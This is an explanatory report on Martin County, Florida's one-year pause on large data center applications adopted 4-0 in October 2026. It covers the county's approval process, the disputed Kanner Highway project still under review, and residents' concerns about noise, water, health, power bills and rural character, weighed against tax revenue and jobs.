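# Martin County, Florida's one-year data center pause and the Kanner Highway project

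## What is a data center moratorium, and what does Martin County control?

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal stop on accepting or approving data centers while a government studies them and writes rules. Martin County, on Florida's Atlantic coast directly north of Palm Beach County, adopted one on October 27, 2026, after residents had spoken against a proposed facility along western Kanner Highway. Its commissioners voted 4-0 to stop taking new data center proposals for up to one year. WJNO's *Another Florida County Votes To Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the county will still consider the Kanner Highway project because its request arrived before an earlier initial vote on the pause.

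### Data centers and the word "hyperscale"

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computer servers that store, process and send out data. Anyone who streams Netflix or pays through Square at a farm stand is using one, according to *Data Centers*, a guide for residents from Calvert County, Maryland. In *Commission discusses how it will address data centers*, Flores, the administrator of Charlotte County on Florida's Gulf coast, said that each facility holds hundreds of servers or more and that their newest use is training and running AI systems. Flores added that the kind now causing both concern and excitement can exceed one million square feet.

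"Hyperscale" is the usual word for these very large sites, which companies mostly build for cloud computing or AI. The word has no standard size threshold, so each local ordinance sets its own, usually in megawatts of electricity, if it sets one at all. According to Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026), the county took its definition from a new state statute, under which a site is a large-scale data center if its expected monthly peak load, meaning the highest average over any 15 minutes, is at least 50 megawatts. The loads of companies that share a site are combined, but those of one company's separate sites are not. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt around the clock, so 50 megawatts is roughly the demand of 40,000 homes.

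Other Florida counties set much lower power thresholds or none. Pasco County's pause starts at 2.5 megawatts and Bay County's at 5, while the pauses in Clay, Nassau, Jackson and Citrus counties have no threshold. Which buildings a data center moratorium stops therefore varies widely by county.

A hyperscale center's electricity use determines most of what it needs from its site. The servers turn nearly all their power into heat, so the center needs large cooling systems, many of which consume water. Transmission lines and a substation bring the power in, and backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the grid fails. WQCS's *Martin County moves forward with data center moratorium* (2026) quotes a resident who gave the Martin County commission much the same list on August 25, 2026, and added roads, pavement and hundreds of acres of land. The resident wanted the county to hold development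 back, but Palm Beach County's staff also counted noise, water use, power use and compatibility with the surroundings among the significant impacts. Flores noted that supporters point to high-wage jobs and other economic benefits.

### The county and its commission

The Florida Legislature created Martin County in 1925 and named it for John W. Martin, the governor at the time. The county is on Florida's Treasure Coast. Stuart, the county seat, is near the ocean, and the county extends inland to Lake Okeechobee. Kanner Highway, also known as State Road 76, runs west from Stuart toward the lake.

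Five commissioners govern the county. Each represents one district, but voters across the county elect all five to staggered four-year terms, according to Martin County's account of the board. A commissioner whose district contains a disputed project therefore faces the same electorate as the other four. The board chooses its chair every year, passes ordinances, sets the county's property tax rate, decides zoning and land-use rules, and appoints a county administrator to run the departments. It meets on scheduled Tuesdays in Stuart, and Martin County's *Your County Government* lists two times for public comment, just after the 9 a.m. start and at 5:05 p.m.

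The commission's membership has changed recently. Martin County's (2025) map of commission districts lists Eileen Vargas, Stacey Hetherington, J. Blake Capps, Sarah Heard and Ed Ciampi for Districts 1 to 5. The county's *Board and Commission Assignments* for 2026/27 lists Christopher Collins but not Hetherington.

Martin County has a long-standing reputation for holding growth back. Heard, a commissioner since the 2002 election, makes controlling over-development a priority, according to the official biography in Martin County's *District 4 Commissioner*. Andino and Scherer (2025), in *New distribution center paves way more large-scale development in Martin County*, wrote that large industrial builders had passed the county over, partly because of its strict zoning. Their example was a warehouse complex with frontage on Kanner Highway, where the developer needed an unusual structural design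 to give tenants tall interiors under the county's 40-foot height limit. The complex has room for 1.2 million square feet in four buildings, so the strict rules made a project of that size difficult but not impossible.

### Where the county's authority stops

The commission controls land use only in the unincorporated area, the land outside any city, town or village. Martin County's *General Provisions*, the opening part of its land development code, apply the code only to that area. Each municipality controls land use within its own limits. Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) give each municipality planning authority over its whole territory and let it plan for adjacent unincorporated land if the county agrees.

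Martin County has five municipalities: Stuart, Sewall's Point, Ocean Breeze, Jupiter Island and the Village of Indiantown. Each has its own elected leaders and makes its own land-use decisions. The county's pause does not apply in any of them, and a developer with a site inside Stuart or Indiantown would take the proposal to that municipality.

Indiantown, an inland village, decides on a moratorium separately from the county. Its council took up a pause in the same week of August 2026 that the county commission began discussing one. Councilmember Janet Hernandez wanted time to review the village's water and utility capacity. The village attorney, Wade Voss, answered that a moratorium would have to go through Indiantown's own planning board and council, with public notice and hearings, according to WQCS's *Indiantown sets special meeting to discuss data center moratorium* (2026). The council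 voted unanimously to hold a special meeting on September 1. A lawyer for Silver Fox 606, an applicant for a data center in the village, told the council that a pause would be improper. That dispute is between the company and the village, and the county's vote on October 27 did not settle it.

### From comprehensive plan to building permit

Martin County issues permits for a large building on unincorporated land only if the building fits the comprehensive plan, the zoning and an approved site plan.

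The comprehensive plan is the long-range document that sets out which land uses belong in which parts of the county. Martin County's is called the Comprehensive Growth Management Plan, and Martin County's *Section 1.1* gives its purpose as protecting natural and manmade resources and maintaining the area's character through orderly growth. If the plan rules out a use, the landowner must first get the plan amended. Alachua County, in north Florida, has told its residents that nobody can build a large data center there until the county changes both its plan and its development code.

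Zoning applies the plan to individual parcels. Each zoning district has a list of permitted uses, and an owner whose intended use is not on the list has to request a rezoning, which would move the parcel to a different district. Under Martin County's *Development Review Procedures*, the Local Planning Agency reviews the request, and the commissioners then decide it based on the county's written standards. A developer may instead negotiate a planned unit development, a custom zoning district whose terms the developer and the commissioners set in a binding agreement.

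A site plan is the detailed layout of a development. The county distinguishes a master site plan, which is conceptual, from a final site plan, which fixes the building footprints, floor area, uses, preserves, buffers, drainage and traffic routes. Every project of this kind needs a final plan, and a project built in phases also needs a master plan. Approval of a master plan allows the applicant to submit final plans, all of which must normally be approved within five years, but it does not allow any construction. Building permits come after the final plan, and a certificate of occupancy follows once the building is fit to use.

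The county administrator decides whether to approve site plans for minor projects, and the commissioners decide for major ones. The size cutoff between minor and major depends on the type of use. In the code's worked example, it is 25,000 square feet of nonresidential floor space. The biggest data centers exceed a million square feet, more than 40 times that size.

For a major project, Martin County sets out six steps:

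1. The applicant meets county staff before applying, which the code makes compulsory for some sites, such as those with wetlands, and for some uses.
2. The applicant submits the formal application.
3. Staff carry out a completeness review, checking that the application contains everything required before anyone judges it on its merits.
4. Staff examine the technical details and write a report, and the applicant revises the plans until staff find that they comply with the rules.
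5. The Local Planning Agency, the commission or both hold public hearings.
6. The county stamps the approved plans.

The administrator has seven working days to decide whether an application is complete. If it isn't, the applicant gets it back with a written list of what is missing and has to file again and pay another review fee. A complete application is only ready for review, since the code expressly separates completeness from compliance with the county's plan and regulations.

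### What a moratorium interrupts

During a moratorium, county officials stop accepting, reviewing or approving applications, so a new project cannot get the rezoning or site plan approval it needs. Another Florida county's draft ordinance, in *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda* (2026), covers development permits, development orders, rezonings and site plans for data centers. A development order is the written decision that grants or denies an application, with or without conditions. Palm Beach County's version also stops applications to amend the comprehensive plan, the earliest stage of the approval process. A moratorium's wording determines whether it affects applications that developers have already filed.

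The underlying rules stay the same during the pause. If a moratorium expires before the county adopts new ones, developers can apply again under the old plan and zoning, and the county has gained only a delay. The pause's value therefore depends on the work officials do in the meantime. Sutton (2026), in *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development*, described Martin County's leaders as considering how to handle future facilities. Palm Beach County's moratorium ends after one year or when its new rules take effect, whichever comes first. In Martin County, Commissioner Vargas suggested in August that the period might need to be longer, telling colleagues that it was "not hard and fast one year", as WPTV's *Martin County commissioners move toward pause on data center development* reported.

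A ban, by contrast, changes the rules and has no expiry date. Commissioners in Hernando County, north of Tampa, stressed this difference when they proposed a pause of up to a year and called it a planning measure, according to WIOD's *Hernando County Considers Pause On New Data Center Projects* (2026). A pause can still lead to a ban. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recounts how Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500. Charlotte County's commissioners sought a ban without a pause first. They agreed that the county was no place for data centers and told staff to draft a prohibition. Florida law restricts new local limits on development, and lawyers disagree about whether those restrictions rule out a pause.

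### How a county adopts an ordinance

A county imposes a moratorium by ordinance, a local law. Most ordinances need only one meeting, with public notice at least ten days ahead. The *2025 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2025) require two advertised public hearings when an ordinance changes the list of permitted, conditional or prohibited uses in a zoning category, or when the county itself rezones ten or more contiguous acres. The statute has no separate rule for moratoriums. WQCS reported in August that Martin County's moratorium would likely need two hearings, and Palm Beach County scheduled two for its own.

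Officials call these hearings the first and second reading. The first hearing must be at least seven days after the first advertisement, and the second at least ten days after the first hearing, so adoption takes at least 17 days from the first advertisement. One hearing must begin after 5 p.m. on a weekday unless a majority plus one of the commissioners (four on a board of five) choose another time. The public may speak at both hearings.

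Commissioners adopt a moratorium at the second reading, but news reports do not always distinguish that vote from the first. WLRN's *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data* (2026) described a 7-0 vote on August 27 as enacting Palm Beach County's moratorium, although county staff had listed that day's hearing as the first reading and scheduled adoption for September 24.

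In an emergency, four-fifths of a county's commissioners can waive the notice period for an ordinance, unless it would change a parcel's zoning or the list of uses in a zoning category. After an ordinary adoption, the clerk has ten days to file the ordinance with the Florida Department of State, and it takes effect on filing unless it sets a later date.

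## How did the commission come to vote 4-0 for the pause?

Martin County's dispute over data centers first focused on Indiantown, where the county commission has no say over land use. In February 2026 the West Palm Beach television station WPTV reported that Silver Fox 606, a company, wanted to build a data processing center of two million square feet on 606 acres at 13820 Silver Fox Road. The center would have had about two-thirds more floor space than the Kanner Highway warehouse complex. Residents objected. Garcia, in *Indiantown proposed data center plans scrapped as village sets record straight*, reported that the company then withdrew its master site plan application through a request to the village manager.

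Attention moved to Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest electric utility, which was asking the village to rezone about 5,700 acres along Kanner Highway. FPL told the council that it could build a data center there but did not commit to building one, and called its application a planning framework. The village manager, Taryn Kryzda, said that FPL had so far indicated plans for a substation and that any data center would need the council's approval. WQCS (2026) reported that the council unanimously approved the rezoning on April 30 after hours of comment in a packed chamber. The land had kept the county's agricultural zoning after the village annexed it, but the annexation had given the village authority over the rezoning. FPL's land is therefore separate from the Kanner Highway project under county review.

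In August, Indiantown's voters replaced three incumbents on the village council. One resident complained to the new council that two data center proposals had advanced through the village's process on August 24 alone. The county commission met the next day.

### The August 25 meeting

Residents raised the subject of data centers during public comment on August 25, when the commission had no vote on it scheduled. Ann Vandersteel told WPTV that she feared hyperscale development would turn "my beautiful rural Martin County" into a data center campus, and listed the environment, property values and who pays as the key issues. Other speakers brought up air quality, noise, water and the electrical system. One argued that residents should not have to wait until a project was approved and built to learn its consequences.

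James Fishback, a former Republican candidate for governor, joined them. He warned about electric bills and the water supply, and asked why the county would want a data center. The warning about bills was probably the weakest of these points. WJNO's *Martin Is Latest Florida County To Consider Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026) noted that a new state law forbids utilities such as FPL from passing data centers' charges on to residential and business customers. The law does not address noise, land or rural character, the residents' main concerns.

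Commissioner Edward Ciampi moved that staff return with a proposal for a one-year moratorium. He said that 38 of Florida's 67 counties either had one or were considering one, but he did not say how many were in each group. His other reason was that the commissioners were not experts and could use the year to hear from people who were. He wanted the pause in place before the hearings began.

Commissioner Stacey Hetherington wanted a presentation first, without a motion committing the board to a moratorium, partly because of doubts about the county's legal position. The county attorney, Elysse Elder, had called the law a gray area but saw a way for the county to proceed. The motion passed 4-1, with Ciampi, Eileen Vargas, J. Blake Capps and Sarah Heard in favor and Hetherington opposed.

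News reports differ on what that vote did. WPTV reported that the commissioners agreed to put a discussion of a possible moratorium on their next agenda. WQCS reported that the motion directed staff to come back with a moratorium proposal, and WJNO added that the commission had set no date to consider it. Hetherington's objection fits the WQCS version better, since a commissioner who wanted a presentation would have had little reason to oppose a discussion.

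### September in Indiantown and Hobe Sound

A week later, on September 1, Indiantown's council voted 4-1 against pausing applications after a lawyer for Silver Fox 606 threatened to sue. WPTV's *Indiantown council votes against pausing data center projects* reported that the members wanted a new legal opinion and wording that could survive a lawsuit before they acted. The village was short of advice because it had just lost both its manager and its attorney.

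Opinion in the village was more divided than at the county meeting. One speaker thought data centers could be "a game changer for the village" with appropriate zoning, and another asked the council to reject the pause so it could keep learning about data centers. Eric Miller, a resident who favored a pause, wanted to know first whether local government could cope with 12 million more square feet of roof. That is six times the floor space of the original Silver Fox plan.

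By then, Silver Fox 606 was bringing its project back. Adam Kramer, the project's executive, held an open house on September 21 for a revised design that would occupy less of the 606 acres, with a building somewhat smaller than the original two million square feet. Kramer called it "waterless" and said it would not use Indiantown's water, according to WIOD's *Indiantown Project Silver Fox Data Center Proposal Re-Submitted With Changes* (2026). If the cooling works as Kramer described, it removes much of the concern about the village's water capacity. It does less to address the heat and noise that worried residents at the open house, and cooling without evaporating water usually takes more electricity. Solache (2026) likewise found in *Indiantown 'Project Silver Fox' data center plan returns with changes* that the new plan had not eased many residents' concerns.

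Meanwhile, the county commission also argued over data centers in mid-September, when it considered a request to rezone property in Hobe Sound, an unincorporated community in the southeast of the county, to general industrial. *Martin County rezoning vote draws data center concerns in Hobe Sound* (Breckenridge, 2026) reports that residents spoke against the request because that category would have allowed heavier industrial uses. The commissioners compromised on limited-industrial zoning, which passed only 3-2. One commissioner worried that the lighter category could still allow a data center, according to *Martin County approves limited-industrial zoning in Hobe Sound* (Garcia, 2026).

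The Hobe Sound vote illustrates a problem that a moratorium can postpone. Commissioners often decide a rezoning before anyone has proposed a particular building. Without specific rules for data centers, they must guess whether a general industrial category will later allow one. A pause on data center applications lets them decide an ordinary industrial rezoning without the immediate risk of admitting a data center, but any new zoning will still be in place when the pause ends.

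### The two readings

Staff had a proposal ready by mid-October, and the first reading was probably on Tuesday, October 13. The commission meets on Tuesdays, and the two-hearing procedure requires at least ten days between readings. On October 15, *Martin County moves closer to data center moratorium* (Breckenridge, 2026) described a yearlong pause as proposed but not yet adopted. WJNO's later report on the adoption also mentions an earlier initial vote.

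The second reading came on October 27, nine weeks after Ciampi's motion. Many of the residents who spoke opposed the proposed facility on western Kanner Highway, while others asked for more study of data centers' effects on nearby communities. The ordinance could satisfy only the request for more study. The Kanner Highway application stayed under review, and Breckenridge (2026), in *Data center still under consideration as Martin County moratorium takes effect*, reported that the project had met requirements and that its developer had submitted it before the second reading.

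The vote was 4-0 on a board with five seats. Sutton called it unanimous, which is accurate for the commissioners who voted. WJNO reported the tally without names. Florida law requires commissioners who attend a meeting to vote unless they have a possible conflict of interest, so the likely explanations for the missing fifth vote are an absence, a conflict or an empty seat.

Hetherington cast the only vote against in August, but nobody voted against the pause in October. Either Hetherington supported it this time or Hetherington was the member who did not vote, so the 4-0 tally does not prove that Ciampi's side had won over its one opponent. Hetherington is absent from the county's 2026/27 committee assignments, but that is weak evidence about who sat on the board in October, because newly elected Florida commissioners take office two weeks after the November general election.

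Indiantown returned to the subject the same week. Its council scheduled a first reading of its own moratorium for November 5 and a second for November 19, according to Breckenridge's *Indiantown sets November 5 meeting for data center moratorium* (2026).

### What the ordinance does

The ordinance stops new applications for large-scale data centers in the unincorporated area while county officials develop regulations. It does not shut down data centers already operating.

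Breckenridge and WJNO described the pause as covering large-scale data centers, while Sutton described a moratorium on data centers without that qualifier. WJNO's report gave no threshold in megawatts or square feet. If Martin County uses the state's 50-megawatt threshold, as Palm Beach County does, a company could still apply for a 40-megawatt center during the pause. A threshold as low as Pasco County's would allow applications only for small server buildings.

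The pause lasts up to one year, so it will end by late October 2027 unless the commission extends it. The commissioners can end it sooner by repealing the ordinance, and they would have good reason to do so once permanent rules were in force. An extension, which Vargas had suggested in August might be possible, would ordinarily require another ordinance, with new notice and another vote.

Staff's main task is to write the regulations. WQCS reported in August that the county would use the year to gather information from experts and the community, as Ciampi had asked. The draft has to reach the commissioners well before the pause ends, because new zoning rules may need two hearings of their own and any change to the comprehensive plan would take longer.

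### Other Florida counties

Martin County acted fairly late in a wave of county pauses. At least ten Florida counties had adopted one by the end of October 2026: Bay, Citrus, Clay, DeSoto, Flagler, Jackson, Martin, Nassau, Palm Beach and Pasco. Ciampi's figure of 38 also included counties that were only considering a pause.

Some of these counties were reacting to a specific project, and others acted before one was proposed. Citrus County, on the Gulf coast, approved its pause after a potential data center near Lecanto was announced. Neighboring Hernando County voted on June 2 to advance a pause before anyone had proposed a center there, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Hernando County leaders move forward with moratorium regulations for data centers*. The sponsor, Commissioner John Allocco, wanted time to study water use and possible health effects. In northeast Florida, Clay County followed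 Nassau County's example. WOKV's *Clay County approves one-year moratorium on data centers* reported that the pause was meant to give the county time to study the consequences and add regulations to the local code. Flagler County's commissioners unanimously adopted a similar plan on August 3, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

DeSoto County's case is the closest to Martin County's. On July 28, four commissioners there voted for a one-year moratorium and the fifth recused himself (Suncoast Searchlight, 2026). The pause exempted rezoning applications for the project of more than 800 acres that had caused months of public opposition. The commissioners had earlier supported that project and tried to speed it up, hoping for millions in tax revenue. In both counties, residents campaigned against a particular data center and obtained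 a pause that applied only to later ones.

Palm Beach County took slightly longer than Martin County. Its commissioners voted 7-0 on July 14 to advertise the ordinance (Palm Beach County, *Large-Scale Data Center Moratorium*, 2026) and adopted it unanimously on September 24 (Dorsainvil, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*, 2026). Martin County's largest neighbor on the coast therefore stopped accepting new hyperscale applications a month before Martin County did, which gave developers looking in the area one more reason to consider sites in Martin County.

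Two other counties chose alternatives to a one-year pause. Hillsborough County (2026), which includes Tampa, told its staff on August 5 to draft a moratorium that would not begin until after October 1, 2027, or until a state law expired. Walton County, in the Panhandle, drafted an ordinance banning data centers outright, calling the protection of natural resources a paramount concern.

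## What is proposed on Kanner Highway, and why do residents oppose it?

The project is a data center near an elementary school, with a floor area of either just under one million or 1.6 million square feet. In its report on the October vote, WJNO placed the project on western Kanner Highway and said residents complain that it is too close to homes and schools. The report does not include the applicant, landowner, parcel, acreage, zoning, power demand, cooling method, water use or a statement from the developer.

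An applicant has to give the county many of these facts, and Florida's public records law lets anyone ask for the file, apart from exempt material such as trade secrets. Martin County also publishes a list of development applications, with each request's description, location, status and record number.

County staff reports give more detail. Martin County's *South Florida Gateway PUD* (2024), a review of an industrial park's request to add 32 acres, identifies the owner, applicant, agent and engineer, the parcel number, the zoning, and the land on every side. Staff listed more than 20 kinds of review for the park, from landscaping to fire prevention, but none for noise or electricity demand, so a report in the same format could omit what a data center's neighbors most want to know. Staff can cover power when a project calls for it. Inside Climate News' *In Florida, an Agricultural Town in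 Need of an Economic Boost* reported that Indiantown's staff described the transformers and transmission feeds planned for Silver Fox.

### Two figures for the size

*'We need answers'* (Hussey, 2026) put the size at 1.6 million square feet on November 20. Twelve days later, *Martin County commissioners explore options to stop proposed data center* (Breckenridge, 2026) put it at nearly 1 million. The two reporters were very probably describing the same project. The one Hussey described is near an elementary school, which matches the complaint at the October meeting. The one Breckenridge described reached the county just before the moratorium took effect, which matches the application still under review. A second data center of that size, filed in the same few weeks, would have had its own news coverage.

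The reason for the gap is unclear. The developer may have reduced the plan in late November, or one figure may cover the whole campus and the other only part of it. Reports on Project Tango, a contested proposal in western Palm Beach County, differ for the second reason. WLRN's *‘Project Tango’ data center faces Palm Beach school board pushback* (2026) reports 4 million square feet of buildings. Stet News' *Neighborhood outrage knocks data center off fast track* (2025) lists nearly 1.8 million square feet for data storage, about half the project, and another 1.9 million for warehouses. The floor areas on the Kanner Highway site plan would settle the question there.

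At either size, the project is far above the county's cutoff for a major development, so the commissioners decide it. Floor area is a poor guide to a data center's effects, most of which depend on its electricity use. A building of one million square feet reaches the state's 50-megawatt threshold if it averages 50 watts per square foot, and large modern centers commonly draw well over that per square foot. The project is therefore probably a large-scale data center under state law, but it could use 60 megawatts or several hundred.

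### Other land on the same road

Florida Power & Light's 5,700 acres, also on Kanner Highway, are easy to confuse with the project. FPL called its rezoning request the Tesoro Groves planned unit development. The land is north and south of the highway and west of Warfield Boulevard, WQCS reported. Indiantown's planning and zoning board approved the rezoning on April 16, two weeks before the village council did. Deana Freeman, the village's community development director, said that there were no buildings, tenants or final site design at that stage, and that the approval reserved no infrastructure capacity.

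Some residents objected to the village's direction even without a specific building to oppose. Carroll Slay McAllister told Garcia that Indiantown had "lost its vision" and was becoming a light industrial community. The village controls FPL's land, so the data center under county review must be somewhere else.

The South Florida Gateway park, west of Kanner Highway and about 0.6 miles south of Southwest 96th Street, is harder to rule out by jurisdiction alone because the county reviewed it. But the 2024 review dealt with warehouses and distribution and did not mention a data center. Being on the same road is too little evidence to connect the park to the data center project.

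### Homes and the school

Residents elsewhere in the region have objected to data centers at very different distances from a school. Project Tango's buildings would be about 1,150 feet west of Saddle View Elementary and Arden, a gated community, according to Stet News, and the Palm Beach County school district has raised concerns about how the project would affect the school. Indiantown's middle school is about two miles from a possible data center, nine times as far. Tim Miller, a resident, called that center a potential health risk and opposed moving Warfield Elementary's pupils to the middle school's campus, according to WQCS's *School board member, residents, call for pause on school merger* (2026).

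Fan noise and generator exhaust are unlikely to matter much at two miles, but both deserve study at 1,150 feet. The effects on water supply and electric bills hardly depend on distance. WJNO gives no distance for the Kanner Highway site, so the complaint that it is too close cannot yet be judged.

The distance that matters is from the generators and cooling equipment to classrooms and bedrooms, not from the property line, because on a large parcel the developer can put that equipment on the far side of the buildings. Palm Beach County is writing rules on how close data centers may be to homes and schools, WLRN reported. Martin County can use its one-year pause to write its own.

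County rules require an applicant to mail notice of a public hearing to property owners within 500 feet of the site, or within 1,000 feet if the site borders or lies outside the primary urban service district, where the county concentrates services such as water and sewer lines. A family as far from the Kanner Highway site as Arden is from Project Tango might not receive a letter. Hussey reported that residents were questioning whether they would have a say in the decision. They can speak at the hearing even if they aren't mailed a notice, but some will have to find out about it themselves.

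### Health

Health is the vaguest of the objections and covers several different risks. Servers produce heat but no exhaust, so the more plausible sources of harm are the diesel backup generators and, for the nearest residents, sleep lost to noise. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which aggravate asthma, and children are more sensitive to them than adults.

Backup generators seldom run, however. Federal rules generally limit emergency engines to 100 hours a year of testing and maintenance, but don't limit their use during an outage. In Florida, the worst case is a hurricane that cuts the grid connection for days. The school would probably be closed, but neighbors without air conditioning would have their windows open.

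Few researchers have measured the air or people's health next to existing data centers, and most published estimates of health damage come from models that convert emissions into expected illness. Hester, a Maryland lawmaker, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the centers have very localized effects on water, air and noise, and that no standards for these exist yet. The claim about standards is too strong for air, because federal limits on outdoor pollution apply near data centers as they do anywhere else, but those limits do not set a minimum distance between generators and classrooms.

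Baxter, a Palm Beach County commissioner, demanded much more of Project Tango's developers, telling Stet News that they would have to "prove beyond a doubt" that the project was absolutely safe for residents. No large industrial building could meet that standard, including a warehouse served by diesel trucks. A more useful test is an estimate of pollution at the school on a generator-testing day and during a long outage.

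For Kanner Highway, the result would depend on the number of generators, how well their exhaust is filtered, and whether the operator tests them outside school hours. It would depend even more on whether the developer plans to produce power on the site, because gas turbines that run every day pollute much more than diesel engines that run a few days a year.

### Noise

Noise is probably the most serious objection for residents of the closest homes. A data center's fans and chillers run day and night, and a level that goes unnoticed at noon can be intrusive at 3 a.m. Neighbors of operating centers in other states have complained of a constant hum, so the problem is real at some sites. But those complaints don't establish how loud this center would be, and a sound reading from another center is a poor guide if its equipment is different.

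The design strongly affects how much noise reaches a given distance. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If one cooling unit produces 60 decibels at 100 feet, about the level of conversation, it would produce about 39 at 1,150 feet, close to the background on a quiet night. A hundred such units together are 20 decibels louder than one, so they would produce about 59 decibels at 1,150 feet and about 40 at two miles. Walls, trees and the buildings would lower these figures, but sound from a long row of units fades more slowly with distance than sound from a single unit.

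The same building can be barely audible or a nightly nuisance, depending on the fans, barriers and layout the developer chooses. An acoustic study would first have to measure the existing night-time sound level at the nearest homes, because a new hum stands out more in a quiet rural area than beside a busy road. It should also report low-frequency sound separately, because the usual decibel scale gives low tones little weight even though they pass through walls more easily than high ones.

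### Water

The cooling method can change a data center's water use by a factor of hundreds. Evaporative cooling removes heat by turning water into vapor. Ocala Gazette's *Hot topic nationally and locally* cites a report by 1000 Friends of Florida, a group that campaigns on growth and planning. The report found that data centers rely heavily on this method and lose most of the water to the air.

Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A center that runs at 50 megawatts produces 1.2 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so removing all of it by evaporation takes nearly half a million gallons, about as much as 1,600 households use. A center cooled only by air needs water for little more than its toilets, sinks and landscaping. O'Grady, who backs a proposed center in Champaign County, Ohio, said it would use as much water each day as 12 homes, WYSU (2026) reported.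 Some people at the meeting doubted that figure, which is plausible for a center cooled by air but impossible for a large one that relies on evaporation.

Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but a data center that uses it can still consume water. The sealed loop circulates water past the servers and can then pass its heat to a second, outdoor system that evaporates water. In DeSoto County, the developer, DCIP Group, promised closed-loop cooling, but Brown, speaking for the developers, estimated that the project would use anywhere from zero to 3 million gallons a day, depending on the final design, according to WGCU (2026). Brown acknowledged that many people would find that answer unsatisfying, and it gives a county almost no basis for planning its water supply.

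The upper part of that range is plausible, given reported use at operating centers. WHYY's *Delaware data center proposal continues to face public opposition* reported that Google's data centers consumed about 8.1 billion gallons in 2024, up from 6.1 billion in 2023. The 2024 figure works out to 22 million gallons a day. It is a company-wide total, so it cannot predict what one building in Martin County would use, but a single center at Brown's maximum would use more than an eighth as much water as all of Google's.

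Private wells are a separate worry. Joshua Haug, a Delaware resident, told WHYY about Beverly Morris of Mansfield, Georgia, who lives 400 yards from a 2-million-square-foot data center. Haug said Morris and others nearby could no longer flush their toilets or drink their tap water. The account is secondhand, and wells fail for several reasons, including drought and disturbance from construction. Haug's account would be a reason to test the wells around Kanner Highway before any building starts, so that neighbors and the developer could later agree on what had changed.

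Martin County's review process is better prepared to assess water issues than noise. In the South Florida Gateway case, county staff would not find the application in compliance until the applicant identified its irrigation water sources. The land was in a wellfield protection zone, where extra rules protect the public water supply. Staff also asked for proof that the new drainage would not harm nearby Roebuck Creek. Officials could ask a data center developer similar questions, as well as how much water the center would need on its highest-demand day and where it would get water in a drought. An ordinance drafted in Delaware goes further and prohibits evaporative open-loop cooling unless the operator uses wastewater.

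### Electricity bills

The worry about electric bills comes from how much power data centers use. 1000 Friends of Florida estimated that a typical AI-focused center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, which is roughly 120 megawatts. A utility may need new lines, substations and power plants to supply that much. If it spreads the cost over all its customers, their bills rise. If the data center pays the full cost and also contributes to the upkeep of the existing grid, other customers can pay slightly less than they otherwise would.

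Florida's new law on who pays weakens this objection considerably, though a lot depends on how regulators apply it. O'Grady, a supporter of the Champaign County project, forecast that it would cause no increase for customers of AES Ohio, the local utility. The hardest case is a center that closes early or never uses the power it ordered, leaving the utility with equipment that nobody else needs. Hester pointed to a related problem, "phantom load", in which developers file duplicate requests in different places, making future demand look larger than it is. Maryland will start a public registry of data centers' energy and water use in January 2027, partly to expose such duplicates.

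The effect on electric rates depends mainly on the project's contract with the utility, especially its minimum payments and any deposit against early closure, and little on the building's design. Martin County's commissioners do not set those rates, so they can do less about this objection than about the others.

### Rural character

Whether a data center would spoil the area's rural character is partly a matter of values, but it also depends on facts that can be checked, such as building height. Project Tango's plan has at least 11 buildings of up to 75 feet, nearly twice the 40-foot limit that the Kanner Highway warehouse developer had to work around. Martin County's limit would keep a data center lower unless the developer negotiated an exception, but a lower building needs more land for the same floor area. Power lines and a substation would also be visible.

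The comparison also depends on what else could be built on the land. If the site is farmland zoned for agriculture, the project would replace it with a building about the size of 20 football fields or more, assuming a single story. If the site is already zoned for industry, the realistic alternative is warehouses. Agricultural land borders the South Florida Gateway park on several sides, so this road already has large industrial buildings next to farms.

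Opponents of Project Tango reject the comparison with warehouses. In a letter to Palm Beach County for a local residents' group, Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law organization, called the AI data center "a completely different animal" from the warehouses and server farm that the county approved in 2016. The letter is advocacy, but its point about industrial intensity is sound, because a warehouse does not need tens of megawatts or rows of chillers. However, the letter's distinction between heavy and light industry tends to obscure the fact that a warehouse brings far more trucks than a data center.

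Residents' environmental concerns overlap with this objection. An assessment of the Silver Fox site in Indiantown found a bald eagle nest and signs of gopher tortoises, a threatened species in Florida. A survey of the Kanner Highway site could find similar wildlife or none. Even if it found a nest, keeping buildings away from it is often easier for a developer than making a million-square-foot development look rural.

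### The case for the project

Supporters of data centers elsewhere in Florida make arguments that could apply to Kanner Highway. According to Charlotte County (2026), proponents cite economic impact, high-wage jobs and the centers' role in AI. Another argument is that a data center can be a relatively quiet use of land the county has already set aside for industry.

Tax revenue is the strongest argument for a data center. Florida's local governments tax business equipment as well as land and buildings, and a data center holds a lot of expensive equipment. Project Tango would cost $2.6 billion, according to WLRN. Each mill of property tax, or $1 per $1,000 of taxable value, raises $1 million a year on $1 billion of taxable value. The center would add no schoolchildren and few commuters, so the county would keep more of that money than it would from a housing development. The revenue shrinks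 as the servers age, unless the operator keeps replacing them.

How much a county should give up for this money depends on how badly it needs the money. Commissioners in DeSoto County, where a citrus disease has devastated the orange groves, hope their data center will fund the county budget without bothering the neighbors. Inside Climate News found that some people in Indiantown also think data centers could bring economic opportunity and a more modern future. Martin County as a whole is much wealthier than DeSoto, and many of its voters have long preferred slower growth to a larger tax base.

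The jobs argument is weaker for a building of this size. Miami Herald's *‘Hiding in plain sight’* reported that Iron Mountain, an information management company, expects to bring 30 jobs to its new 150,000-square-foot data center in Miami. At the same ratio, the Kanner Highway project would have about 200 permanent jobs at one million square feet and 320 at 1.6 million. This estimate is rough because very large centers often need fewer people per square foot. The jobs may well pay better than warehouse work. Construction would employ many more people, but only for a few years.

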